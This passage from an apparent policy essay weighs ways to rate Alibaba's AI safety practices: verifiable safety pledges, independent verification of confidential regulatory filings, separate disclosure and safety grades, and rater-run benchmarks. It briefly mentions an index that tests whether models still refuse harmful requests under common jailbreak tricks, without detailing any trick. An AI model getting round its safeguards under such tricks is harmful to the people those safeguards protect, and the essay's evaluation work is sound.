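The simplest improvement would be to replace the three foreign schemes with one indicator of whether a company has signed a public safety pledge that outsiders can check. The CAICT commitments could then count alongside the Seoul ones. Reviewers would have to compare the wording, because the Seoul pledge is more demanding. Companies that sign it agree to define what level of risk is intolerable and not to release a model if they can't keep its risks below that level. Reviewers would also have to check whether companies kept their promises, since Z.ai and Mistral signed the Seoul pledge but had published no framework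 by June 2026.

Giving credit for regulatory filings would be more ambitious. Alibaba could show a confidential assessment to an independent organisation, which would publish a short statement of which model the company tested, for which risks, and whether the tests came before release. The public would learn whether the tests took place without seeing anything that could help an attacker. The same arrangement should be open to American companies, which also keep some test results private.

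The hard part is finding a verifier that both Alibaba and foreign readers trust. One candidate is the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that the association had elevated experts who seemed genuinely concerned about catastrophic risks, but expected political tensions to make cooperation with the United States difficult. Concordia AI has relevant experience, but it has worked for or with two of Alibaba's competitors.

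A verifier would also have to name the models, which CAICT mostly didn't do when it tested Qwen's coding models. If Alibaba's filings contain nothing about weapons or loss of control, verifying them would only confirm the F for risk assessment.

The Institute could instead give separate grades for what a company discloses and for how safe its practices appear, with "unknown" as a possible result for the second. This would be more accurate about Alibaba than a single F, and it would help with grading Western companies too. But "unknown" sounds better than F, so a company with bad test results would have even less reason to publish them.

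Raters can avoid the problem of disclosure by testing models themselves. Artificial Analysis combines four public tests with one of its own, which checks whether a model still refuses harmful requests when people use common tricks to get around its safeguards. Alibaba doesn't have to publish or sign anything to do well on such an index. But refusal tests can't show whether anyone at Alibaba has the authority to stop a dangerous release, or what happens to an employee who asks to stop one.
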